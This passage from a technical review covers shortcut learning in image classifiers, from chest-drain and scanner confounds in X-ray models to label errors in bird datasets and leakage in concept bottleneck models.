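| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network's internal score was, but its score in Indiana was lower in all four unbalanced versions. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of those scores is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. Pooling the real data didn't obviously make the network worse in Indiana, where the pooled network scored 0.815 and networks trained on a single source scored 0.725 and 0.756. The main harm was that the internal score was a misleading measure of how well the network could recognise pneumonia.

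The fault here is mostly in the sampling, because the dataset combined hospitals with very different rates of disease. The labels also contributed, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

Restricting the data to one hospital might not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

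A retinal dataset has an even simpler version of the same fault. Its images of diabetic retinopathy came from one collection and the images of its six other classes from others. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) reports an audit in which the rule "1,024 pixels wide means diabetic retinopathy" was right for 11,221 of the 11,223 images, so a network could learn that rule without using any feature of the eye.

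### Surgical ink

The ink markings that doctors draw around suspicious moles can create a structural conflict too. Winkler and colleagues published the best-known study of their effect on melanoma classifiers in 2019. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes how a network moved several benign moles into a more serious category when they had markings next to them, and how its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly clears, fell significantly.

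When doctors mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, the ink predicts melanoma even if the labels are accurate and the sample is representative. If a network relies on the ink, its prediction partly reflects the doctor's judgment, so it isn't an independent second opinion. Photographing the moles before marking them would remove this cue.

How useful the ink markings are for predicting a label also depends on the task. The same paper kept marked images in its own dataset, which contained only melanomas. Every lesion had to be removed, so the markings were probably less useful for predicting the type of melanoma.

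### Recovering subclasses by clustering

Checking every image for drains, ink and scanner types takes a lot of work. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, try to find the subclasses automatically with a method called GEORGE:

- **Train an ordinary network** on the coarse labels.
- **Cluster its features.** For each image, the program takes the values in the network's second-to-last layer, compresses them, and sorts the images within each class into groups with similar values. It chooses the number of groups itself.
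- **Train a second network** with group DRO, the worst-group method from the Waterbirds experiments, using the clusters as groups.

A network's prediction depends only on the features it computes from an image, so it would do equally well on two subclasses with identical features. If it does worse on one, their features must differ.

On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% without background labels. The 22-point gain the paper highlights comes from a variant that chose the final network using validation data with more of the rare birds. The table compares the results on three other datasets with those of group DRO given the true subclasses. The digit task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 when most of the 8s are missing from the data.

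| Score on the worst or hardest subclass | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, blond hair (accuracy) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a coloured patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The skin images come from ISIC, a public dataset in which 48% of the benign lesions have a brightly coloured patch beside them. The lesions with patches are easy to classify, which helps explain the ordinary network's overall AUC of 0.957. In 70% of runs, clustering also separated a group of benign lesions without patches, most of which had needed a biopsy. The labels didn't include this clinically meaningful subclass, and the program found it without any information about biopsies.

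Giving the second network information about the subclass didn't improve its performance, and neither did giving it the true subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a model does poorly on because they are rare from subclasses that are hard because they resemble the other class. Giving a subclass more weight in training can help only with the first kind.

On CelebA, the clusters were poor. In the cluster that best matched blond men, only 14% of the images showed blond men. Using features from the pretrained BiT network raised this to 93% and raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, but these features gave worse results than the method's usual ones on the other datasets. The method has no automatic way to choose which features to use.

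Clusters can also make a failure look milder than it is. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's accuracy was 76.8% in the worst cluster but 63.3% in the true worst group. The cluster result would still have alerted a designer who had seen only the overall accuracy of 97.3%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler clustering method. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster where the model made few errors and 17% of those in a cluster where it made many. A person comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the problem. On MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the method barely separated the known subclasses.

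*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so their features may not reveal failures that this variation causes. This is compatible with Sohoni and colleagues' argument. If noise makes a network less accurate, the features of noisy images must differ from those of clean ones, but the noisy images may not form a separate cluster.

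### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent networks still learn to use chest drains when drains predict pneumothorax in the training data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and most other patients did not. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 when distinguishing pneumothorax patients with drains from patients with neither. When the pneumothorax patients had no drains and the other patients did, the AUC was 0.23, far below chance, because the network usually gave the higher score to the patient with the drain.

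They treat this as a problem of calibration. If 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax, a calibrated network that sees only a drain should give a score of 0.75. Their correction rescales the scores as though the disease were equally common in both groups. With a common rate of 50%, it is

corrected odds = original odds × (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of the patient's group that has the disease in the training data. For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.75, the odds of 3 to 1 become 1 to 1, a score of 0.5. If 25% of patients without drains have the disease, a score of 0.25 in that group also becomes 0.5. The drain no longer affects the result, and only what the network detected in the rest of the image remains.

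Kina and Petersen fit the correction for each group on validation images. It brought the AUC to 0.73 in both tests, so the network had learned something about the lung as well. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The evidence is also limited because the test sets contained only 100 images and a classifier with an AUC of 0.84 produced the drain labels for one of the two datasets.

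The same study tested foundation models, large pretrained networks that researchers reuse for many tasks. These models did better overall, but a classifier built on one of them was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about patients without them.

The training sets in that study were biased on purpose. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used the NIH data as they were. They trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text, and got an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. The gap is much smaller than in 2019, but the newer figures seem to come from comparing sick and healthy patients within each group. A program that only detected drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap,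 so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real chest X-rays. Its experiments indicate that leading models trained to recognise many conditions at once may use shortcuts. The paper suggests that this kind of training is a cause, since a model can use signs of one condition to predict another that often accompanies it.

Finding a cue in a model's features does not show that the model relies on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the scanning site can be read from the features of brain-scan models before they have learned anything from data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators change the suspected cue and keep the clinical content the same, which amounts to a contrastive test.

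### What regulators ask for

In January 2025 the FDA, the main US regulator of medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The FDA warns that models may rely on correlations without a plausible biological mechanism, and recommends evaluating performance across subgroups of the intended patients, defined for example by healthcare setting, input device, sex or age. A manufacturer could report results for all of these subgroups without separating patients already treated with a chest drain from untreated ones. But the FDA also asks in the draft for a description of the clinical circumstances in which doctors will use the device. For a pneumothorax alarm, that description should make clear that untreated patients matter most.

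The draft is not binding. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, but sets no current requirements.

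*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises testing separately on subsets defined by medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanning equipment. This is possible only if someone has recorded that information.

### Why finer labels are hard to get

In the most direct remedy, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, experts list the important subclasses in advance and label them. Labelling only the test set takes less work and is enough to reveal a failure. But experts can list only the subclasses they think of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. Labelling every combination of medical, demographic and visual characteristics may be impossible in practice.

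Drain labels predicted by a network can be wrong. The NIH collection came without drain labels, and researchers later added them by hand for only 3,709 pneumothorax cases. For the other patients, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a network trained on those cases. They looked closely at five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for a similar detector, but the held-out test images came from the same manually labelled set, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on patients without a pneumothorax.

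Experts also disagree about how to label images. *Beyond high hopes*, a review of research on machine learning in medical imaging from 2019 to 2021, lists high variability between annotators among the field's common problems. Radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues point out, so a label taken from a report partly depends on who wrote it. Labels may also leave out minor findings. When a radiologist rechecked MURA, the original labels had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease.

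Performance on rare subclasses is hard to measure even with perfect labels. In a hip-fracture study that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reanalysed, a network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the 90.0% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The network also found 91.1% of the 81 fractures of a type called cervical. If being subtle and being cervical are independent, only about five fractures would be both, too few to show whether the network can detect such fractures.

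## Bird species datasets: what a finer task costs to define and label

In the Waterbirds dataset, "waterbird" covers albatrosses, puffins and mallards, which look different but usually share a background. A designer who wants a network to classify images by the bird rather than the background could train it to identify the species instead, because a lake doesn't help distinguish a mallard from a grebe. Birds are a good case for studying how much work this finer task takes to define and label, because researchers have built large datasets of bird species and ornithologists have checked several of them.

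### CUB-200-2011 and NABirds

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 of each. Wah, Branson and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each species on a list from an online field guide (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). Several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then filtered the results. Workers also drew a box around each bird, marked 15 body parts and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a particular colour.

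The task was hard for the programs of the time, and Wah and colleagues' baseline classified only 10.3% of the full photographs correctly. It is also hard for people. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some pairs of species apart, including many sparrows, and most of the workers who filtered the photographs presumably weren't birdwatchers.

Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on CUB test images. The same caution applies to Waterbirds, where researchers usually start with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

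NABirds is a later dataset that relied on people who know birds. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, describe how they built it with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. It has 48,562 photographs of 400 North American species. The ornithologists found that even species was too coarse a label, because males, females and young birds of one species can look very different. They therefore divided the species into 555 "visual categories", so that two species of hawk, for example, became six categories. (The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *NABirds Dataset* page gives the number of categories as both 700 and "more than 550".)

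### Who can label a sparrow

Van Horn and colleagues gave the same quizzes to Mechanical Turk workers and to birdwatchers reached through Facebook. Each quiz had ten photographs of either sparrows, with 37 possible answers, or shorebirds, with 32. Everyone could browse galleries of the possible species. The birdwatchers made between a quarter and a half as many errors as the workers, and typically took about 8 seconds per photograph, compared with 19 for the workers.

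A majority vote of ten workers still got more than 30% of the labels wrong, and a single birdwatcher did better. Voting removes mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes that most of them share.

When the task was to click on the parts of the bird, the two groups were equally accurate and the paid workers tended to be faster. Almost anyone can mark where a bird is without the birdwatching knowledge needed to label its species reliably. This fits the background-swapping experiment on Waterbirds, where one annotator's rough masks of 287 birds were enough.

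### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Ornithologists checked all of CUB and found 494 wrong labels, which is 4.2% of the photographs (Van Horn and colleagues give 4.4%). In 252 cases the bird belonged to none of the 200 species, and in the other 242 it belonged to a different one of the 200.

To see how much such errors matter, the researchers had experts label every Flickr search result for 40 of the species. They then trained the same kind of classifier on different selections of these photographs, varying how many Mechanical Turk votes a photograph needed to be included, and tested each version on expert-checked labels.

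| Training photographs | Number | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All search results, unfiltered | 6,475 | 78% |
| At least 3 votes | 5,002 | 77% |
| At least 4 votes | 3,410 | 75% |
| 5 votes | 1,277 | 68% |
| Approved by experts | 5,257 | 78% |

About 19% of the unfiltered photographs showed the wrong bird, but training on them worked as well as training on the photographs the experts selected. Strict voting did more harm than good because it discarded so many correct photographs. In a separate simulation on NABirds, randomly mislabeling 5% or even 15% of the training photographs raised the test error by much less than that.

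Wrong labels in the test set are a bigger problem. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score about 95%, and its score won't show that the errors are in the labels. By 2023 the best systems scored 93% on NABirds. If NABirds had CUB's rate of label errors, wrong labels could account for more than half of the remaining 7%.

Random labelling errors do little harm in training because no simple rule predicts which photographs are mislabelled. When errors follow a pattern, though, a network can learn it.

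The filtering also introduced a bias that the error rate doesn't capture. For an average species, the workers rejected 11.6% of the photographs that did show it, and these tended to be the most difficult ones. A dataset built this way will have too few photographs of birds in odd poses or poor light, which would help distinguish a rule based on the bird from one based on its usual surroundings.

### Gulls, sparrows and other unsettled categories

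The categories that expert labels use limit how good those labels can be. In an essay for the series *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Thorp describes how the herring gull goes through seven distinct plumages, from juvenile to breeding adult. It also has five subspecies, whose plumages can develop in subtly different ways. If each subspecies looked different in each plumage, a designer could divide this one species into 35 categories.

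NABirds covers the 400 most common of the nearly 800 bird species in mainland North America. It includes 12 gulls but not the Iceland gull. A classifier trained on NABirds with the usual softmax divides all its probability among its labels, so it will always identify an Iceland gull as some other bird.

The NABirds labels for the white-throated sparrow repeat an old mistake. The dataset divides its 202 photographs of the species into "white-striped" and "tan-striped/immature", after the stripes on the bird's crown. The two colours are genetic forms. According to Sridharan, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, tan-striped sparrows keep their tan stripes as they age, but the annotators followed a traditional view that tan stripes mean a young bird. The second label therefore combines tan-striped adults with immature birds, and a classifier that learned it perfectly could not distinguish between them.

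Sridharan also counts 10,131 photographs labelled "male" and only 1,163 labelled "female". Some photographs are labelled as both a female and an immature male, apparently because the annotators couldn't decide. Biologists disagree about the boundaries of some species, so a label that was correct in 2015 may not stay correct.

A coarser label doesn't guarantee agreement either. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 10,668 image-label pairs for *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, using 23 everyday labels, of which "bird" was the most frequent. They asked at least 19 people whether each label fit its image, with more people for the harder pairs. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached two thirds of the answers. Contestants had picked these images to confuse image classifiers, so the rate would be far lower for ordinary photographs. But some of the disagreement was about what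 the question meant, such as whether a drawing of a bird counts.

### ImageNet's wild animals

ImageNet's makers consulted no wildlife experts. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) asked 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images for ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes. They found that 12.3% of the images were labeled as the wrong animal. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. When the specialists were evenly split, the researchers counted the label as correct, so the true rates may be higher.

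Four classes were more than 90% wrong, and a fifth was exactly 90% wrong:

| Class | Wrong images | What many of them show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | pet ferrets |
| Rock crab | 96% | – |
| Tailed frog | 96% | – |
| Kit fox | 92% | the young of other foxes, also called "kits" |
| European goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches |

These errors follow patterns, unlike those in Van Horn and colleagues' simulation. The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal that few people photograph. Nearly all the wrong images in its class show domestic ferrets indoors. If the training images have the same fault, which is likely because the same process produced them, a network will learn to label pet ferrets indoors as black-footed ferrets. These wrong answers will then count as correct on the validation set.

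The audit also found that 11.9% of the classes overlap with another class (a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, for example, but "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes) and that 11.5% are unclear. In a longer preprint of the same work, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) compare classes that name a single species with classes that cover several. Labelers without the expertise to give the finer detail made more errors when asked for it, mislabeling 15.5% of the images in the single-species classes compared with 9.2% in the broader ones.

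The broader classes have fewer wrong labels but the same kind of hidden imbalance as the merged medical labels. Every ImageNet image labelled "jay" does show a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A network could therefore do well on "jay" while failing on most jay species.

### Counting the combinations

A designer might try to leave no room for shortcuts by photographing every species in every condition. Suppose there are 200 species, as in CUB, and that a bird can appear in 5 habitats, 4 poses, 3 kinds of light and 3 seasons:

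200 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 36,000 combinations

CUB has roughly one photograph for every three of the 36,000 combinations. Ten photographs of each combination would make 360,000 images, about 30 times as many as CUB has. With the 555 categories of NABirds, there would be 99,900 combinations, and ten photographs of each would make about a million images.

Labelling is not the main obstacle. At 8 seconds per photograph, birdwatchers could label 360,000 images in 800 hours, and Van Horn and colleagues think volunteers could realistically label about 100,000 bird images in a week. Paid experts would cost more. Luccioni and Rolnick's audit cost nearly $10,000 for 13,450 images, and at that rate 360,000 images would cost about $270,000, though their experts answered several questions about each image.

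The designer could also use fewer photographs. Ten of each species in each of the 5 habitats would make 10,000 images, slightly fewer than CUB has. If the pose, light and season of each photograph were chosen at random, none of these conditions would predict the species except by chance. Photographing every combination of species and conditions would mainly help with testing, because the designer could then check whether the network fails on a particular combination.

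Finding the photographs is harder, because birds aren't distributed at random. Puffins don't live in bamboo forests, and many migratory birds are absent for part of the year. For some combinations of species and habitat, there may be no photographs at all. If one in a thousand photographs of a species shows it in an unusual habitat, finding ten means looking through about 10,000.

### Habitat as evidence

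Birds' preferences for certain places also make habitat useful to a birdwatcher. Suppose a photograph shows a pale gull, and its plumage alone favours an Iceland gull over a herring gull by 4 to 1. If herring gulls outnumber Iceland gulls by 100 to 1 on that beach in that month, the combined odds are

4/1 × 1/100 = 1/25

so the chance that it is an Iceland gull is only about 4%. (The numbers are invented, but Thorp, who has spent many evenings looking through the gulls in Brooklyn Bridge Park, has only once found an Iceland gull on his own.)

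*Birdsnap* (Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes an online field guide that uses records of sightings to estimate how likely each species is at a given place and date. Adding these estimates significantly improved recognition. A designer can see a separate estimate like this, update it when a species moves, or leave it out, which gives it an advantage over a habitat rule that a network has learned from the pixels. She might leave it out when studying whether a species is spreading, because it would lower the program's confidence in sightings outside its known range.

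### Whether finer labels reduce shortcuts

Finer labels make a shared cue less useful. Suppose that 50 of the 200 species are waterbirds, that all species are equally common, and that every bird is on its usual background. With the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", a network that uses only the background can bring its loss almost to zero. With species labels, it can do no better for a waterbird than divide its probability equally among the 50 species, for a loss of log 50 = 3.91. To lower that loss, it has to learn features other than the background.

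The background still helps. A network that assigned equal probability to all 200 species would have a loss of log 200 = 5.30, so using the water lowers the loss on waterbirds by 1.39. The background also helps with the fish in ImageNet. In the classes for tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar, 61.6% of the images include people, often an angler holding up the catch. An angler's hands are good evidence that the answer is one of these fish, though they are little help in telling a tench from a sturgeon.

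A network trained to tell species apart may still learn a shortcut. Each species has only about 59 photographs, and many of them could come from a few photographers or a single nesting colony. Traces of the camera or the nesting site in the images would then help predict the species.

New labels can themselves create a cue. Miao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and solutions for automated avian recognition in aerial imagery*, trained a ResNet-50 on aerial pictures of seabirds near Cape Cod. Experts labelled two species of scoter, a kind of sea duck, and put images that were too coarse to identify in a third class, "Unknown Scoter". These images had about a third as many pixels as the identified ones. The class therefore describes image quality rather than species, and the network assigned 40.7% of black scoters and 61.9% of white-winged scoters to it. When the researchers left the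 class out, accuracy on black scoters rose from 55.6% to 96.3%. They didn't test whether the network used resolution to recognise the class, but little else separates it from the other two.

The same study shows that finer labels can leave some classes with very few examples. There were 6,246 training images of the common eider and 17 of the long-tailed duck, and the network recognised 99.0% of the eiders and none of the long-tailed ducks. Adjusting the training to favour rare classes and adding a method for using the unknown scoters fixed this at Cape Cod, though the test there had only five long-tailed ducks. On Lake Michigan, where the pictures were sharper, the adjusted network recognised only 50.2% of 231 long-tailed ducks.

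Removing a troublesome class doesn't necessarily remove the errors. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) describes a program that mistakenly detected grape diseases in unfamiliar images, often assigning them to one class. After the researchers deleted that class, the program assigned such images to other diseases, for a total of 7,056 false detections. When they kept the class but changed how it was annotated, the total was 5,971.

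There is better evidence that finer labels make networks learn more features. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, found that networks trained only on coarse classes often neglect the detailed patterns that distinguish finer classes. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, prove something similar for a simple two-layer network. Suppose most cats differ from most dogs in the shape of their ears. A network trained on "cat" and "dog" can get a low loss from ears alone, and will then do badly on a close-up of fur. If it has to name the breed, it can lower its loss by learning each breed's own features, which it can then use when the ears aren't visible.

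The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors and that each breed's features really belong to it. The first assumption is doubtful for labels as fine as species, given the 15.5% figure for ImageNet. The second excludes shortcuts from the start. If most of the puffin photographs carried one photographer's watermark, the same reasoning suggests that species labels would help the network learn the watermark.

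Experiments with larger networks suggest that a designer can get most of the robustness benefit of pretraining without labels as fine as species. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes were the most robust after further training on another task. Merging the classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness only slightly, and even networks pretrained with 5 classes were significantly more robust than networks with no pretraining.

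Finer labels don't always improve accuracy, though. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues trained small networks on either two coarse classes or their subclasses, and tested all of them on the coarse task. On several datasets, subclass labels helped when there were few training images for the size of the network and hurt when there were many. The effect also depended on how the subclasses were grouped. Subclass labels consistently helped when the task was to tell cats and trucks from dogs and cars, but never helped when it was to tell cats and dogs from cars and trucks.

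They attribute this to how much the coarse and fine tasks overlap. Features such as wheels separate vehicles from animals, so learning to tell a cat from a dog doesn't help with that task. With the mixed grouping, the network has to tell them apart anyway. If they're right, subclass labels add least to ordinary accuracy when one easy feature already gives the coarse answer, as water does in Waterbirds. But Pirovano and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images from the same source, so any benefit for ducks on lawns wouldn't show up. A more direct test would be to train one network on the species in Waterbirds and another on the two coarse labels, then compare their worst-group accuracy.

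### Making the rare photographs

A program can make images that nobody could photograph, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest. Pasting each of CUB's 11,788 birds onto 5 habitats would give 58,940 images in which habitat no longer predicts species, without relabeling any birds. Roder and Schweighofer's results suggest that this would work well, but it changes only the background, so each species would still have only the poses and plumages in its roughly 59 original photographs.

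An image generator could in principle draw the bird in a new pose or in winter plumage. Someone would have to check that it was still the right species, and the quizzes suggest that only a birdwatcher could do that. Even a few wrong birds can do real damage, as Alavi's experiments showed. Generators also learn from existing photographs, so they are probably least reliable for combinations that people rarely photograph. Alavi's generator often failed even to swap the background, which is much easier than drawing the crown stripes of a particular sparrow.

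## Attribute labels and masks: specifying how the answer is reached

A species label is more detailed than "waterbird", but it still gives only the answer. A designer can also specify how to reach it. One way is to label the attributes a birdwatcher would use, such as wing colour and bill shape, and train the network to predict those first. Another is to mark the parts of each image that shouldn't matter and penalise the network for responding to them.

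### Predicting the attributes first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a classifier into two functions. The first, g, takes a photograph and produces a score for each attribute, or "concept". The second, f, takes those scores and predicts the species. The scores are called a bottleneck because f receives nothing else about the photograph. For CUB, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes and a single linear layer for f.

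They trained the two functions in three ways. Let x be a photograph, c its true attributes and y its species. L_C is the loss on the attributes and L_Y the loss on the species, each summed over the training photographs:

independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)

sequential: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

joint: f and g together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

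In the independent version, f learns from the true attributes but receives g's predictions at test time. In the sequential version, f learns from those predictions and can adapt to g's mistakes. In the joint version, the species loss also changes g, so the attribute scores can shift in any way that helps predict the species. The weight of the attribute loss, λ, was 0.01 on CUB.

A user can also correct the scores. If the network scores "red wing" highly but a birdwatcher sees that the wing is black, she can lower the score and get a new answer. Koh and colleagues also tested this on knee X-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten findings such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the findings reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

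### Changing the backgrounds

To test whether the bottleneck reduces reliance on backgrounds, Koh and colleagues made a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of the CUB images and gave each species its own type of background in the training set, so all the robins might appear against the sky. In the test set they reshuffled the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

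| Accuracy | Species, CUB | Attributes, CUB | Species, reshuffled backgrounds | Attributes, reshuffled backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | – | 37.3% | – |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% | 92.8% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 50.4% | 92.8% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 51.8% | 93.1% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on ordinary photographs and raised it by 13 to 15 points when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues say the gain comes from species sharing attributes. If 50 of the 200 species have black wings, black wings appear in training against 50 kinds of background, so no single background predicts them well.

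This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. In the training set, the background still determines the species, and the species determines every attribute. A network could therefore fit the attribute labels perfectly by learning which 50 kinds of place go with black wings, though looking at the wing is presumably easier. On Waterbirds, an attribute such as webbed feet would correlate with water almost as closely as the label does, so the bottleneck would give little protection. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the attributes and on how the conditions change.

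### Leakage and mislocated attributes

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found two separate problems, one of which is leakage, where an attribute score carries information about the answer beyond the attribute itself.

They tested for leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one finding in the bottleneck. The lowest error achievable from the true value of a single finding was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten findings, so the single score must have contained more information than the finding. This is possible because a score can take any value, while a finding has only a few levels. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 could both mean that a bone spur is present while also separating moderate arthritis from severe.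 Independent and sequential models, in which the severity loss doesn't affect g, had errors much closer to those from the true findings.

The second problem is that a score may come from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. On CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both independent and joint models, so training g without the species loss doesn't prevent it. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps may be poorly suited to this purpose, so the maps are weaker evidence than the one-finding test.

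### How the shortcut moves to the attributes

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) traced much of the problem to the attribute labels. The crowd workers' answers for individual CUB photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, even a photograph that shows only a crow's head is labelled "black wings".

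The species-level labels agree with the workers' original answers for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain of raises this to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent, as can happen when males and females differ in plumage.

A network that output what the workers saw would therefore be about 82% accurate on these labels. Koh and colleagues' networks reached almost 97%, which probably required recognising the species by other means and then giving its usual attributes. A calibrated rule that is right 82% of the time has a loss of 0.47 per attribute, while a rule that always recognises the species can get close to zero. This is a structural conflict like the one in Waterbirds, except that the attribute is the label and the species is the shortcut.

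Saralajew and colleagues looked for this shortcut in a model that computes each attribute score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could find the exact patch behind each score. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the right body part for 80% of the head attributes they tested but only 18% of the body attributes. The model judged wings, bodies and tails mostly from the head, which is a good guide to the species. With the workers' original labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

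Blurring parts of the bird gave a similar result. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring another part lowered the scores of the attributes describing it by only 0.135.

They also tested a concept embedding model, a later design that represents each attribute with a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part lowered its attribute scores by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user could not have told from the scores why the prediction changed. Corrections become unreliable for the same reason. If the model has learned to treat "curved bill" as evidence of a particular species, a birdwatcher who corrects that score after looking at the bill may not get the effect she expects. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly.

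### Repairs, and a defence of leakage

One proposed fix is to turn each score into a yes or no so that it can't carry extra information. But with species-level labels, the list of yes-or-no answers can still identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the concept embedding model's scores with 69.7% accuracy using the full scores and 69.5% using the yes-or-no versions.

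Another repair adds a term to the loss. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual loss requires a score to predict its attribute but doesn't stop the score from containing other information. Their added term penalises that other information. This targets leakage, but if the attribute label itself varies with the species, information about the species still helps to predict the label.

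Other methods try to control where the evidence comes from, for example by adding a loss for misplaced attributes or by first dividing the image into parts. Saralajew and colleagues' test model guarantees that each score comes from a small patch. This restriction lowered attribute accuracy to 90.4%, from 95.8% for a similar model that could use the whole bird, and lowered the species accuracy obtainable from the scores from 72% to 43%. The model still relied on birds' heads, so limiting the size of the region isn't enough to make a model use the right one. Training on the workers' original labels reduced the bias towards heads, but species accuracy fell further, to 25%.

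Some of that loss is unavoidable with these attributes. When the researchers trained classifiers on the workers' answers alone, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. A model given photographs could score higher using the same attributes, because the workers' answers are noisy and a photograph shows degrees of colour and shape that a yes or no leaves out. But the result suggests that a model that scores above 70% is using more than the 112 named attributes.

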